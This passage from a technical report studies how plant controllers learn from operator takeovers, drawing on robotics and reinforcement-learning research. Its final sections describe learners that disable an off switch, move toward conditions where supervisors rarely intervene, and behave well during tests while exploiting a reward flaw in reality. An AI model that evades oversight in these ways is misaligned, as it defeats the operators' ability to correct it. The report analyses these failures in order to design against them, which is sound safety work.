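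The method also trains several networks and uses their disagreement as a measure of doubt about the controller. It sets a warning threshold at the average doubt over the last quarter of takeovers. In simulation, the controller had 12 times as many collisions per meter when it started above this threshold as when it started below it. A plant could switch to the fallback controller when doubt exceeds such a threshold. But if an operator takes over because of a radio call, the networks may well agree, and including this takeover would then lower the threshold and cause false alarms.

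Kelly and colleagues warn that HG-DAgger is unsuitable where the expert cannot quickly recognize and respond to danger. A column usually gives operators time to respond, but problems develop slowly and are easy to miss. Because the training data begin at the takeover, if the operator takes over late, the learner learns how to recover from a bad state but not how to avoid it.

### Corrections in a reinforcement learner's memory

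A controller trained only to imitate cannot distinguish good corrections from bad ones, but adding reinforcement learning allows it to do so. In *Human-in-the-Loop Methods for Data-Driven and Reinforcement Learning Systems*, Goecks (2020) developed an early training sequence of this kind for simulated drones, starting with demonstrations, then adding interventions and finally reinforcement learning.

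The best-known later system is HIL-SERL, which Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024) describe in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*. It keeps two memories, one that starts with 20 to 30 demonstrations and one that collects experience from training. The operator's corrections go into both memories, while the learner's own steps go only into the second. Each training batch draws half its data from each memory, so corrections make up a larger share of the training data than of the running time. The reward is 1 when an image classifier classifies the task as complete and 0 otherwise, apart from a small penalty for unnecessary gripper movements in some tasks.

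Luo, Xu and colleagues used HIL-SERL to train robot arms on tasks such as inserting a memory card and fitting a timing belt. Most tasks took 1 to 2.5 hours of training. HIL-SERL succeeded in every test trial, compared with an average of 49.7% for imitation, and took 5.4 seconds on average, compared with 9.6. The imitation controllers were trained with HG-DAgger and a similar amount of human help, except in two tasks where corrections were impractical.

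The corrections mattered a good deal in some tasks. With 200 demonstrations but no corrections, the robot succeeded in 48% of memory-card insertions and never assembled a car dashboard. It still succeeded every time at flipping an object in a pan, a quick movement that leaves little time for corrections.

Luo, Xu and colleagues advise against repeatedly giving long corrections that end in success, especially early in training. The learner then overestimates the value of its current state, because its estimate includes a success that the person produced. This is a serious problem for a plant, where a takeover may last an hour and usually ends with the column back to normal. Engineers should therefore check the learner's value estimates against runs that it finished without help.

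HG-DAgger and HIL-SERL remain common baselines. *ReF-HIL* (2026), for example, compares both with a method that shapes the value estimates around human actions.

### Learning a value without a task reward

Designing a reward is difficult, and operators' corrections can partly replace one. Peng, Liu and Zhou (2025), in *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots*, present a method called PVP4Real that learns values from takeovers alone. In each state where a person is in control, it trains the value estimate toward

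Q(x, human's action) = +1 and Q(x, learner's proposed action) = −1

It then spreads these values to other states with the Q-learning rule from the start of this report, leaving out the reward:

Q(x, u) = γ max Q(x′, u′)

With γ = 0.99, for example, an action that leads to a state worth +1 ten steps later has a value of about 0.90. The learner can therefore choose actions that lead toward situations the person handled well, even in states where nobody intervened. A cloning term also keeps its actions close to the person's.

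Peng and colleagues trained a four-legged robot and a wheeled delivery robot from scratch. Each task took 2,000 steps, or about seven minutes of supervision, and training finished within 15 minutes. In a corridor, the delivery robot drove straight in all 20 trials, avoided static obstacles in 85% of trials and moving people in 90%, and made every emergency stop correctly. A policy trained by behavioral cloning on about 2,000 steps of demonstrations scored 25%, 50%, 45% and 60% on the same four tests, in that order. The four-legged robot learned to follow a person through a sharp turn that never occurred in training, while behavioral cloning failed in all 20 trials.

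These are large differences, but in the real-world tests Peng and colleagues compared the method only with cloning. The method also assumes that the person's action is always right and that the learner's action is acceptable whenever nobody intervenes, but the column's operator may have been busy elsewhere. The values don't reflect how much was at stake, so a correction that saved 1% of the steam gets the same +1 as one that prevented flooding.

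The table compares what three learners would take from the same hour at 8 t/h of steam.

| Method | What it learns | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | Use 8 t/h in these conditions | Corrections good enough to copy |
| HIL-SERL | How much reward followed 8 t/h | A reward that covers both production and safety |
| PVP4Real | 8 t/h is worth +1, and the proposed 10 t/h is worth −1 | A record of both actions at every step |

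### How people intervene in practice

Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) tested some of these assumptions in *Q-OIL*. Eight people familiar with remote robot operation each supervised a simulated arm on three tasks while it trained with HIL-SERL. The 24 runs produced about 200,000 steps, of which about 40,000 were human corrections. To score the corrections, the researchers trained a reference controller for each task and used its value estimates to judge how far each state was from success.

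People tended to take over when progress had stalled. Just before a takeover, the estimated value had stopped rising or had fallen over the preceding steps, though the learner's latest action was about as good as at other times. The researchers turned this into a rule that predicts a takeover when progress over a recent window is too small. On new data, the rule predicted 61% of takeovers, compared with 45% for a rule based on bad individual actions, but more than four in five of its alarms were false. The study protocol may explain part of the finding, because people were supposed to step in when they thought the robot was failing or making too little progress.

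The corrections were often poor. The researchers scored each action by dividing the time needed to finish after it by the time needed after the best action, so a perfect action scores 1 and worse actions score higher. Demonstrations averaged 1.91 and corrections 3.16, and 30.1% of takeovers left the robot further from success than when the takeover began. Even so, the human's action was better than the robot's in 52% to 70% of corrections, depending on the participant. The score may exaggerate some errors, because the same delay counts for more when the robot is close to finishing.

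Corrections also often followed a different strategy from the one the learner eventually adopted. A person might grasp an object from the left when the robot was learning to grasp it from the right. Both grasps can work, but a learner that copies the person too closely may switch between them. On a column, an operator might respond to a high pressure drop by cutting steam while the controller is learning to cut the feed.

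HG-DAgger and PVP4Real treat every correction as the right answer, and these findings are evidence against doing so. Teegavarapu and colleagues propose using corrections to guide exploration instead, through a bonus that the next section describes. Plant operators may well correct more skillfully than the participants, who steered a simulated arm with a hand controller while watching two camera views. A plant can check this, for instance by measuring how often the pressure drop was lower 30 minutes after a takeover than when the takeover began.

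The study also matters to engineers who test learners with a simulated operator. Four people supervised six learning methods on two tasks, and the methods ranked in the same order under a simulated supervisor that followed the progress rule. One that responded to bad individual actions made HG-DAgger look better than it was. With real people, HIL-SERL failed to learn within the 8,000 or 12,000 steps allowed, so its perfect scores in 2024 do not carry over to every setting.

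### Letting a learned agent intervene

If people mostly step in when progress stalls, a machine might be able to do some of this work. Deng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *UniIntervene*, added a second learned system to HIL-SERL that watches for stalled progress. Its risk score is

R = (1 − V) × Σ γⁱ(ε − ΔV)

where V is the estimated progress from 0 to 1, ΔV its change in each recent step, ε the change expected per step, and γ a factor that gives older steps less weight. Suppose a robot is 30% done and should gain 0.02 per step. Leaving out γ, ten steps without any gain give a risk of 0.7 × 0.20 = 0.14. One step that loses 0.04, among nine normal ones, gives only 0.7 × 0.06 = 0.04. The agent therefore responds to a lasting stall more than to a brief setback. It then searches past interventions for a similar situation, picks a good state that the robot reached later in that run, and steers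 toward it.

Deng and colleagues report an average success rate of 88% on five tasks, compared with 81% for HIL-SERL alone. With 20 test runs per task, chance could explain that difference. The drop in human control, from 34.3% of training steps to 14.6%, is more convincing.

An agent trained in advance may keep helping after the controller no longer needs it. In *UniIntervene++*, Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026) therefore let the agent learn during the controller's training. It chooses between leaving the controller alone, guiding the robot back to a demonstrated path, and running a short program written for the task. The agent receives a small penalty each time it helps. At regular intervals, it has to leave the controller alone for a while. These periods get longer if the controller keeps making enough progress without straying too far from the demonstrated path, and shorter if it strays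 too far or causes a safety stop.

The table shows averages over five robot tasks. AutoSERL is another automated system, which guides the robot using a single demonstration.

| Method | Success | Steps under human control |
|---|---|---|
| HIL-SERL | 83.7% | 54.0% |
| AutoSERL | 73.7% | 14.3% |
| UniIntervene | 83.7% | 18.8% |
| UniIntervene++ | 89.7% | 0.8% |

The amount of human control also seems to depend on the supervisor and the setup. When HIL-SERL learned to wipe a whiteboard, people controlled the robot for 30.5% of steps in the first study and 63.1% in the second, although both groups came from the same university and used the same type of robot arm.

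A plant could use a similar agent to switch to the fallback controller when a disturbance has lasted too long. The plant would have to count these switches separately from operator takeovers, because otherwise the override rate would fall when the agent switched before the operator did, even if the learning controller had not improved. The operator would still need a way to take over. Deng and colleagues note that people remain important for rare, unsafe or unfamiliar failures, and UniIntervene++ keeps human takeover outside the agent's control.

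### What changes in a plant

Delays are much longer in a column than in PVP4Real's robot tasks, where observations from the past second were enough. A column controller needs at least the past 15 minutes, including its own moves, because a takeover at 02:14 may be a response to steam it added at 01:55. Progress is also harder to measure because a column in steady operation, unlike a robot with a task, has nothing to finish. The idea of stalled progress fits better during startups, product grade changes and recoveries from upsets than during steady operation.

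Takeovers are also much rarer on a column than in these studies. In the Q-OIL study, people were in control for about a fifth of the steps. With one 48-minute takeover per 50 automatic hours, a column operator would be in control for 1.6% of the time. At one step per minute, PVP4Real's 2,000 steps would take 33 hours, and many 33-hour periods would contain no takeover. HIL-SERL's equal sampling from its two memories could then do harm. If a month's 14 takeovers were the only data in the first memory and were equally long, each would supply one twenty-eighth of the training data, even if it was highly unusual.

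A training simulator is a better place to collect corrections. It can run faster than the real column, start from difficult states and let the learner make mistakes, while operators get practice in manual control. An advisory period on the plant, like the one at Yokkaichi, would also help. If operators enter the value they prefer whenever they refuse a recommendation, the controller gets labels much like DAgger's, but only when the operator has to make a decision anyway.

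Corrections from several operators may contradict each other. Each run in the main Q-OIL study had one supervisor, so the study does not show what happens when four crews correct the same controller. Engineers should therefore compare the crews' corrections before combining them. If one crew cuts steam and another cuts feed, agreeing on one procedure with the operators is safer than letting the learner average the two.

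The purpose of the correction may matter most. A robot's supervisor usually tries to finish the task, but a plant operator first tries to make the column safe. Suppose the operator cuts the steam from 10 to 8 t/h and leaves it there for an hour, although ten minutes would have been enough. Five-sixths of the data from that takeover then show 8 t/h in conditions where 10 would have been fine. HG-DAgger would train the controller to imitate these overly cautious actions, and PVP4Real would assign them the highest value.

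HIL-SERL could make the opposite mistake. If the reward counts only production, the operator's cut could be scored as an error, because the data include the lost production but not the flood that the cut prevented. The reward therefore needs a penalty for coming close to flooding, such as one that rises with the pressure drop. Engineers can also divide each takeover into the moves that made the column safe, the wait, and the return to normal production. The safety moves are useful for learning how to respond to a hazard, while the wait should count for little unless the operator confirms that it was necessary.

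## Using the takeover itself as a reward or penalty

Operators' corrections are often poor, but their decision to take over may still be sound, because noticing a mistake is usually easier than correcting it well. Luo, Dong and colleagues (2023) built reinforcement learning from intervention feedback (*RLIF*) on this idea. The takeover is the only source of reward, and the method does not assume that the operator's actions are worth copying.

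### A reward of −1 before each takeover

The learner's last move before a takeover gets a reward of −1, and every other step, including the operator's, gets 0. If a column's controller adds steam at 02:13 and the operator takes over at 02:14, the 02:13 move gets the −1. An off-policy algorithm then trains on all the data. The highest possible total reward is 0, so the algorithm looks for a policy that causes no takeovers.

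Luo, Dong and colleagues give the example of a safety driver who brakes hard just before a collision. A learner that copies the driver learns to brake hard, whereas RLIF can learn to avoid such situations.

The method depends on when people take over. For their simulations, the researchers assumed that

P(takeover in state x) = β if Q_ref(x, operator's action) > Q_ref(x, controller's action) + δ, and 1 − β otherwise

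Here Q_ref is the operator's judgment of how good an action is, and δ is the shortfall the operator tolerates. With β = 0.95, the operator misses 5% of the bad actions and takes over after 5% of the acceptable ones. The model treats judgment and skill separately, so it allows for an operator who can recognize a bad steam move but isn't good at running the column by hand.

The researchers also derived a limit on how far the learned controller can fall short of the best possible one:

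V* − V_learned ≤ min(V* − V_ref, V* − V_op) + δε ÷ (1 − γ)

Each V is an expected total of discounted task rewards. V* is the value for the best policy, V_op for the operator's own control, and V_ref for the policy behind the operator's judgment. The last term is an allowance for small errors that the operator lets pass, where ε measures how often the learned policy's actions differ from those of the other two. For DAgger, the imitation method from the previous section, the limit contains only V* − V_op and the allowance. If the best policy earns 100, the policy behind the operator's judgment earns 95 and the operator's control earns 40, the limit is 5 plus the allowance for RLIF and 60 plus the allowance for DAgger. With γ = 0.99, the allowance is 100δε, which can be large.

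The proof assumes a stricter operator than the simulations use, one who also takes over whenever the controller's action is clearly worse than the reference policy's. Under the simulated rule, a controller that copied a weak operator exactly would trigger as few takeovers as any other controller. The bound therefore does not explain why RLIF greatly outperformed weak operators in simulation.

The table shows some of the results. In the pen task, a simulated robot hand must rotate a pen to a target position, and scores are success rates in percent. The other two tasks use simulated walking and hopping robots, with scores scaled so that a reference expert gets about 100.

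| Task | Skill of the simulated operator | RLIF | RLIF with random takeovers | HG-DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pen | About 90% | 88 | 43 | 73 |
| Pen | About 40% | 81 | 34 | 60 |
| Pen | About 10% | 64 | 28 | 29 |
| Walker | About 20% | 103 | 19 | 12 |
| Hopper | About 15% | 108 | 75 | 25 |

All the methods started from 50 expert demonstrations, and a policy cloned from these scored 54 on the pen task. With the weakest operator, poor corrections made HG-DAgger do worse than that. The demonstrations may also have helped RLIF outperform its operators.

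### The operator's timing

Random takeovers removed most of RLIF's advantage on the pen task, and milder errors of judgment also hurt performance. On the walker task, Luo, Dong and colleagues varied how well a 20% operator judged when to take over. The score was 103 when Q_ref came from an expert-level policy, 67 when it came from a 60% policy and 34 when it came from a 10% policy. An expert operator with the 10% judgment averaged 79, with large differences between runs. The learner therefore did better with a weak operator who timed takeovers well than with an expert who timed them poorly.

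People timed their takeovers well enough for RLIF to work in two robot tasks. A robot arm learned to insert a peg within 20 minutes and succeeded in all 20 test trials, and it unfolded a cloth in 95% of trials. But when four people supervised simulated robots in a study by Teegavarapu and colleagues, neither RLIF nor HIL-SERL learned in the steps allowed. People tend to step in when progress stalls, so a −1 on only the last action before the takeover may penalize the wrong action.

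### Spreading the penalty over earlier moves

Iavorskaia, Dietz and colleagues (2026), in *Res-HIL*, penalize several moves before each takeover. Their robot runs a fixed controller, trained by imitation, and a learner adds corrections to its actions. A plant could similarly add learned corrections to an existing MPC. The penalty is

λ × ρⁱ for the move i steps before the last automatic one, with i = 0, 1, …, I − 1

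With λ = 0.05, ρ = 0.6 and I = 3, the last three moves lose 0.05, 0.03 and 0.018, a total of 0.098. Only the first two takeovers in an episode count, so the penalties cannot exceed 0.2, compared with a reward of 10 for success. This keeps the learner from giving up on the task to avoid takeovers.

On an easy peg-insertion task, the full method reached 100% success after eight minutes. Without the takeover penalty, it reached 92% after 30 minutes and still needed frequent help. Without the term that imitates the operator's corrections, it reached only 20%. The timing of takeovers was useful, but the corrections mattered more, at least on this one task.

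The robot made seven moves a second, so three moves covered less than half a second. Now suppose a controller makes one move a minute, and the process temperature takes 20 minutes to start responding to steam. The operator sees the temperature climbing and takes over at 02:14. No move after 01:53 could have affected what the operator saw, but the robot's settings would penalize the moves from 02:11 to 02:13. Extending the window to an hour would hardly help, because with ρ = 0.6 more than 99.99% of the penalty would still fall on the last 20 moves.

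The window has to start 20 minutes earlier. If the temperature responds gradually after the delay, the penalty should also fade more slowly. With ρ = 0.933 it halves every ten minutes, and 30 moves would cover the period from 01:24 to 01:53. Setting λ to 0.0075 keeps the total at 0.098:

0.0075 × (1 − 0.933³⁰) ÷ (1 − 0.933) ≈ 0.098

Ordinary value learning also carries a penalty back in time. With γ = 0.97 per minute, a penalty of −1 at 02:13 becomes −0.97²⁰ = −0.54 at 01:53. But the harmless moves in between are penalized even more until the learner has seen enough takeovers to tell which moves matter, and a plant may not have that many. The learner's state must also include at least the last 20 minutes of moves, or it cannot connect the steam at 01:53 with the temperature at 02:13.

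The right penalty window depends on what the operator objected to. An operator who writes "temperature too high" is objecting to a result, so the window should account for the delay between the controller's moves and their effect. One who writes "it keeps adding steam" is objecting to the latest moves, so the penalty should fall on those. If the operator took over because of a radio call about a failing pump, none of the controller's moves should be penalized. A plant also has no episodes, so the cap on penalties should apply to each upset, to keep a cluster of takeovers from being counted many times.

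### The vehicle that stayed at its starting point

A badly designed penalty can stop a learner from doing anything useful. In *Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization*, Li, Peng and Zhou (2022) trained a simulated car without a task reward. The car's value estimates ranked the person's actions above its own, and it also learned to minimize a cost for takeovers. *HAIM-DRL* (Huang, Sheng and colleagues, 2024) extended the method to reduce disturbance to the traffic behind the car. Both groups tested changes to the takeover cost.

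| Takeover cost | Success, Li and colleagues | Success, HAIM-DRL | What the car did in tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| A constant 1 | 0% | 2% | Stayed at its starting point |
| None | 0% | 2% | Drove toward the edge of the road |
| Scaled by the difference between the two actions | 83% | 85% | Usually reached its destination |

Each failure comes from a single training run, but the two groups found the same pattern. Li and colleagues attribute the stationary car to the delay between a mistake and the takeover. The car may already be steering away from danger when the person takes over, in which case a constant penalty falls on the right action. If good and bad driving are penalized equally, staying still is a safe choice. The equivalent on a column would be a controller that never moves its steam setpoint and leaves every disturbance to the basic loops.

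Their remedy is to make the cost depend on how far the person's action h differs from the learner's action a:

cost = 1 − (a · h) ÷ (|a| |h|)

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two actions, each a pair of numbers for steering and acceleration. The penalty is 0 if the actions point the same way, 1 if they are at right angles and 2 if they are opposite. It applies only at the first step of the takeover. If the person starts by doing what the car was already doing, the penalty is almost 0.

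This formula would fail on a single steam valve. Steam flows are always positive, so if the controller proposes 10 t/h and the operator chooses 8, both values have the same direction and the penalty is zero. Dividing the difference by the allowed range would be better. If the steam can vary by 5 t/h, the penalty is 2 ÷ 5 = 0.4. The operator may have chosen 8 partly because it is a round number, so the penalty should be capped, and small differences should carry none.

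Two other findings matter for plants. In both studies, success fell to about 40% when the person took over less often and kept control for longer, as plant operators usually do. Li and colleagues also found that their car drove more cautiously than cars trained by ordinary reinforcement learning, because people tended to rescue it by slowing down.

A fixed penalty is less dangerous alongside a task reward, which gives the learner a reason to keep moving. In *Prioritized Experience-based Reinforcement Learning with Human Guidance for Autonomous Driving*, Wu, Huang and colleagues (2021) argue that a fixed penalty p at the start of each takeover leaves the best policy unchanged. They use the rule from the section on objectives that adding γΦ(x′) − Φ(x) to a reward does not change which actions are best. If Φ is p/γ in unacceptable states and 0 elsewhere, entering an unacceptable state adds exactly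 the penalty p. The argument requires that people always take over just before such a state and always judge states the same way. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that this is hard because judgment varies between people and with fatigue.

The proof also omits a step that matters on a continuously running plant. The same formula would cancel the penalty when the process leaves the unacceptable state, but nothing cancels the fixed penalty. If two policies earn the same task reward from production but one causes an extra takeover each week, the penalty lowers that policy's total reward. Engineers should therefore assume that any takeover penalty can change which policy is best.

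### Rewarding the operator's moves

The car that drove toward the edge of the road made the opposite error. Its value estimates included the person's rescue, so provoking a takeover looked like a good move. An explicit bonus for takeover steps can have the same effect. Suppose each minute of a 48-minute takeover earns a bonus of 0.1. With γ = 0.97, the bonuses are worth

0.1 × (1 − 0.97⁴⁸) ÷ (1 − 0.97) = 2.56

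at the start of the takeover. A standard learner passes this value back to the previous state, so the steam move that alarmed the operator gains about 2.5.

Teegavarapu and colleagues use such a bonus to guide exploration. Their method, Q-OIL, keeps the bonus from flowing back by maintaining two value estimates. It trains them toward these targets:

Q_task(x, u) → r + γ Q_task(x′, u′)

Q_opt(x, u) → r + b + γ Q_task(x′, u′)

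Here r is the task reward, u′ is the learner's own choice in the next state, and b is the bonus, which is zero outside takeovers. The second estimate is biased upward for the operator's action, but both estimates use Q_task for all later steps. In the example, each of the operator's moves gains 0.1 and the move before the takeover gains nothing.

The learner chooses actions with a high Q_opt and also imitates the operator's actions with a small weight of about 0.1. As takeovers become rarer, they make up a smaller share of the data and the bonus matters less. Some of the bonus can still spread to similar states and actions, because a neural network gives them similar values.

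The researchers tested the separation by varying the bonus b from 0.01 to 0.5. As b grew, success on simulated robot tasks hardly changed for the learner with two estimates but fell for the learner with one. In a simple grid world, the learner with one estimate overvalued all the squares it had visited and got stuck before reaching the goal.

Q-OIL did better than all five other methods when the four people supervised simulated robots. On three tasks with a real robot arm, its success rate was 10 to 50 percentage points higher than the other methods', and it required almost 30% less human effort, though one person supervised all the training. The researchers then used Q-OIL to improve a pretrained controller for two-armed robots and compared the method with reinforcement learning plus imitation of the corrections.

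| Two-armed task | Success with Q-OIL | Success without the bonus | Steps under human control, with and without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putting a bottle in a backpack's side pocket | 50% of 30 trials | 0% of 30 trials | 18.1% and 25.2% |
| Pouring coffee beans from a test tube | 70% of 10 trials | 30% of 10 trials | 10.7% and 23.8% |

Chance could explain the difference in pouring, but not the one in the backpack task. The advantage was largest when the corrections were poor. With perfect simulated operators, most methods learned quickly and HG-DAgger was competitive.

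Like HIL-SERL, Q-OIL needs a task reward that covers both safety and production. A small bonus will not make up for a reward that ignores safety, and a large one would favor the operator's cut in steam even when the operator was only practicing manual control.

### Reward, constraint or review

Simulator training is the best time to include takeovers in the reward, because engineers can rerun the same situation without the takeover to see whether the column would have flooded. They can then remove the penalty for takeovers that turned out to be unnecessary.

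On the plant, a takeover should affect the reward only if the operator objected to something the controller did, the engineers can tell roughly which moves were responsible, and no measurement captures the harm. If the operator was worried about flooding, penalizing high pressure drop is better than penalizing the takeover, because the penalty applies whether or not the operator notices the problem. It also gives the controller less reason to influence the operator's decision, although a controller can learn to avoid takeovers without an explicit penalty. Any takeover penalty should be small compared with the reward for production, and engineers should check that the trained controller still responds to disturbances.

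A penalty doesn't suit a limit that the plant must never exceed, because a large enough reward can outweigh it. Suppose a takeover subtracts 5 units from the learner's reward, but running close to flooding earns 6 extra units before each takeover. The learner will keep provoking takeovers. Raising the penalty to 50 might stop this, but could also produce a controller that hardly moves. If takeovers by several crews point to the same physical limit, and an engineer has confirmed it, the limit should become a constraint on the pressure drop rather than on the number of takeovers, which would still let the controller flood the column when nobody was watching.

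An engineer should review all other takeovers before they affect training. These include takeovers that were for practice or maintenance, were caused by a faulty sensor, had no clear reason, or are disputed among crews. With only a dozen or so takeovers a month, a few wrong labels could noticeably change what the controller learns, and reading every record is still practical.

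## How a controller can learn to avoid overrides

A learning controller can lower its override rate by avoiding hazards, which is the intended result, or by avoiding the operator's response to them, which removes a correction the plant relied on.

Both a takeover penalty and an ordinary production reward can teach a controller to avoid the operator. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gives the example of a warehouse robot that receives a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying in a box from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person shuts the robot down and carries it inside, so it receives no reward. The average reward for carrying boxes is therefore 0.5, less than for sorting, and the robot learns to stay indoors, even though nobody penalized the shutdowns and the owners still consider the outdoor work more important. Takeovers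 that cut production can have the same effect on a column's controller.

### Two routes and two update rules

Suppose a controller can change a column from one product grade to another by two routes. Route A is fast and gives a reward of 10 if the controller completes it. Operators watch it closely, and half the time they take over and finish the change with a slower procedure, which gives a reward of 4. Route B gives a reward of 8, and nobody supervises it.

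From the executed actions, the controller learns that halfway along route A, carrying on is worth 10 and the slower procedure is worth 4. It then has to value the earlier decision to take route A, and it does so by bootstrapping, which means using a later estimate to update an earlier one. The result depends on which later action it uses. Leaving out discounting, the two rules give:

its own best action: Q(A) = max(10, 4) = 10

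the executed action: Q(A) = ½ × 10 + ½ × 4 = 7

Q-learning follows the first rule and chooses route A. SARSA follows the second and chooses route B.

The second controller correctly estimates what the plant earns from route A with its present operators. But the reward may leave out the reason they watch that route, and route B may have hazards that nobody is looking for. The controller has moved to route B, where operators don't correct its mistakes, and its override count has dropped to zero, which looks like success. If the operators later trust the controller on route A, that route will be worth 10, but the controller will have mostly stopped trying it.

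### Safe interruptibility

Orseau and Armstrong call a learner safely interruptible if interruptions during learning leave no lasting bias. In the long run, it should behave as if nobody would ever interrupt it again, so it neither avoids nor seeks interruptions.

Their definition has three parts: a function I(x) that determines whether to interrupt in state x, an interruption policy that replaces the learner's own, and a probability θ that the learner obeys. The executed policy is

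θI(x) × (interruption policy) + (1 − θI(x)) × (learner's policy)

Safe interruptibility treats an interruption as a temporary change in the learner's own behavior instead of an event in the process it controls. A learner that can follow one policy while learning the value of another is then unaffected by interruptions in the long run. Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible and that SARSA is not. SARSA becomes safely interruptible if it updates values using a next action drawn from its own policy instead of the action that was executed.

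The proof requires the learner to try every action in every state again and again. If operators always intervened in some state, the learner could never try its own actions there. Orseau and Armstrong therefore let θ start below 1 and rise slowly, for example as

θ = 1 − c ÷ ln(t)

where t is the number of steps so far and c is a constant between 0 and 1. Until θ reaches 1, the stop button sometimes does nothing. With c = 1 and one step per minute, about one press in 14 would still fail after a million minutes, or almost two years. A smaller c makes failures rarer but also gives the learner fewer chances to try its own actions.

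No plant could accept such a button, so the learner has to get its trials from a simulator or from variation in when operators intervene.

### The modified-action decision process

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, extended the analysis to other ways of changing a learner's actions. Their modified-action decision process adds one element to the usual states, actions and rewards:

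P(u | π, x)

This is the probability that the process receives action u in state x when the learner's policy is π. Without overrides, it is the probability that π assigns to u. Langlois and Everitt call π the virtual policy, which corresponds to the proposed actions in an override record, and the resulting behavior the empirical policy, which corresponds to the executed actions. The rule can depend on the whole policy, so it also covers a supervisor who intervenes because of how the controller behaved in a test.

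The study compared four algorithms, including Virtual SARSA, which is the modified version of SARSA that Orseau and Armstrong proposed, and Empirical SARSA, which uses the executed action. It also tested evolution strategies, which try many variants of a policy and keep those that earn the most total reward.

| Algorithm | How it values the next state | Can learn to steer away from overrides | Can learn to make its proposals look acceptable |
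|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | By its own best action | No | No |
| Virtual SARSA | By an action drawn from its own policy | No | No |
| Empirical SARSA | By the executed action | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategies | Not at all; they compare total rewards | Yes | Yes |

The last two columns describe two kinds of evasion. A controller can move the process toward conditions where operators intervene less, or it can adapt its proposals to avoid triggering an override. Empirical SARSA does only the first, because it accounts for later overrides but chooses its current action as if operators were certain not to override it.

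Langlois and Everitt proved that, under any override rule, Q-learning and Virtual SARSA converge to the right values for a process without overrides, as long as the learner keeps experiencing every action in every state. Empirical SARSA converges only if a consistent set of values exists, and they constructed a small example with no such set.

### The off switch and the whisky

Two of their experiments used simple grid tasks from *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017). In both, a simulated robot loses 1 point per step and gains 50 for reaching a goal.

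In the off-switch task, the robot reaches its goal through a corridor, where half the time a supervisor stops it and holds it until the episode ends. The robot can prevent this by taking a detour to press a button that disables the off switch. In the whisky task, the robot can gain 5 extra points by drinking a flask of whisky on its way, but afterward 90% of its actions are random.

| Algorithm | Disables the off switch | Drinks the whisky |
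|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No | Yes |
| Virtual SARSA | No | Yes |
| Empirical SARSA | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategies | Yes | No |

The results match the theory, although some Virtual SARSA runs alternated between strategies in the off-switch task. Langlois and Everitt attribute the alternation to a fixed learning rate.

No algorithm did well on both tasks. An algorithm that ignores every change to its actions leaves the off switch alone, but it also ignores damage to itself. On a column, a series of moves that makes the steam valve stick would be the equivalent of the whisky. A controller trained only on the flow that reached the column would plan as if it could still choose any flow, so it would not learn to protect the valve.

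Langlois and Everitt point out that designers can control which changes a learner ignores by choosing which action to record. If the record holds the action before a change, the learner takes that change into account as part of the process. The column's controller should therefore train on the command as it stands after any operator override but before any valve fault. One of the column simulator's four versions of each command meets both conditions and also comes before the interlocks. Training on that version would teach the controller to avoid trips as well, which is usually desirable because an interlock responds to a measured hazard rather than a person's judgment.

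In a third experiment, the learners' reward had a flaw they could exploit both in a simulation and in reality. A supervisor tested each policy in the simulation and aborted the real task if the policy exploited the flaw during the test. Q-learning and Virtual SARSA exploited it in both settings, so the supervisor kept stopping them. Empirical SARSA learned to work in the simulation, where nobody intervened. Evolution strategies learned to behave well in the test and exploit the flaw in reality, and they received the most reward. Langlois and Everitt consider Q-learning and Virtual SARSA arguably preferable, despite their low reward, because they make the flaw obvious to the supervisor.

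### Why "off-policy" is not enough

Leike and colleagues had already tried the off-switch task with two neural-network learners. A2C, which is on-policy, learned to press the button. Rainbow, an off-policy relative of Q-learning, did not, but to get this result the researchers had to change it to learn from the executed action instead of the proposed one. They trained each learner 20 times, for a million steps each time, and left out the worst quarter of the runs.

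They attributed the difference to whether the learning is on-policy or off-policy. Langlois and Everitt showed that this distinction alone is not enough to predict what a learner will do. Virtual SARSA is on-policy but ignores overrides, just as Q-learning does. Empirical SARSA and evolution strategies are also on-policy, but they respond to overrides differently from Virtual SARSA and from each other. A learner's response depends on what it uses to value its earlier decisions.

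An off-policy learner can also respond to overrides if it uses multi-step returns, which add up the rewards actually received over several steps before bootstrapping. Leike and colleagues turned multi-step returns off in Rainbow because, with three-step returns, Rainbow quickly learned to avoid the whisky. In the grade-change example, a two-step return includes the 10 or the 4 that the plant received, so even Q-learning would value route A at 7.

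Engineers have good reason to use multi-step returns on a column that takes 15 minutes to respond. They can do so if each return stops adding rewards when the operator takes over, then adds the estimated value of the learner's own best action at that point.

Q-learning also offers no protection when supervision works through the reward. In another of Leike and colleagues' tasks, the agent lost 30 points for taking a shortcut, but only when a supervisor was present. Both A2C and Rainbow learned to take the shortcut when the supervisor was absent. An explicit takeover penalty can have the same problem, because the controller can learn where it applies.

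### The cost of ignoring overrides

A controller that ignores overrides will keep proposing actions that operators reject. In Langlois and Everitt's third experiment, Q-learning and Virtual SARSA started with the intended behavior by chance and earned almost 2 points per episode. Training taught them to exploit the flaw, and their reward fell to about −3 because the supervisor aborted the task each time. More training would not have helped, because their estimates already rated this behavior as the best.

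On a plant, operators would have to keep stopping the same move, and they might well clamp the controller or switch it off.

The controller also does not learn about the hazard. Suppose operators take over on route A exactly when the column is about to flood, and a flood would cost 20. Nothing that the controller measures distinguishes these cases from the others. Without supervision, route A would be worth

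½ × 10 + ½ × (−20) = −5

The first rule still values route A at 10 and the second values it at 7, because the operators prevented every flood. The first controller keeps choosing route A, so the plant depends on the operators catching the problem every time. The second controller chooses route B and avoids the flood, but only by accident. If the slower procedure had been worth 8 instead of 4, the second controller would have valued route A at 9 and chosen it too.

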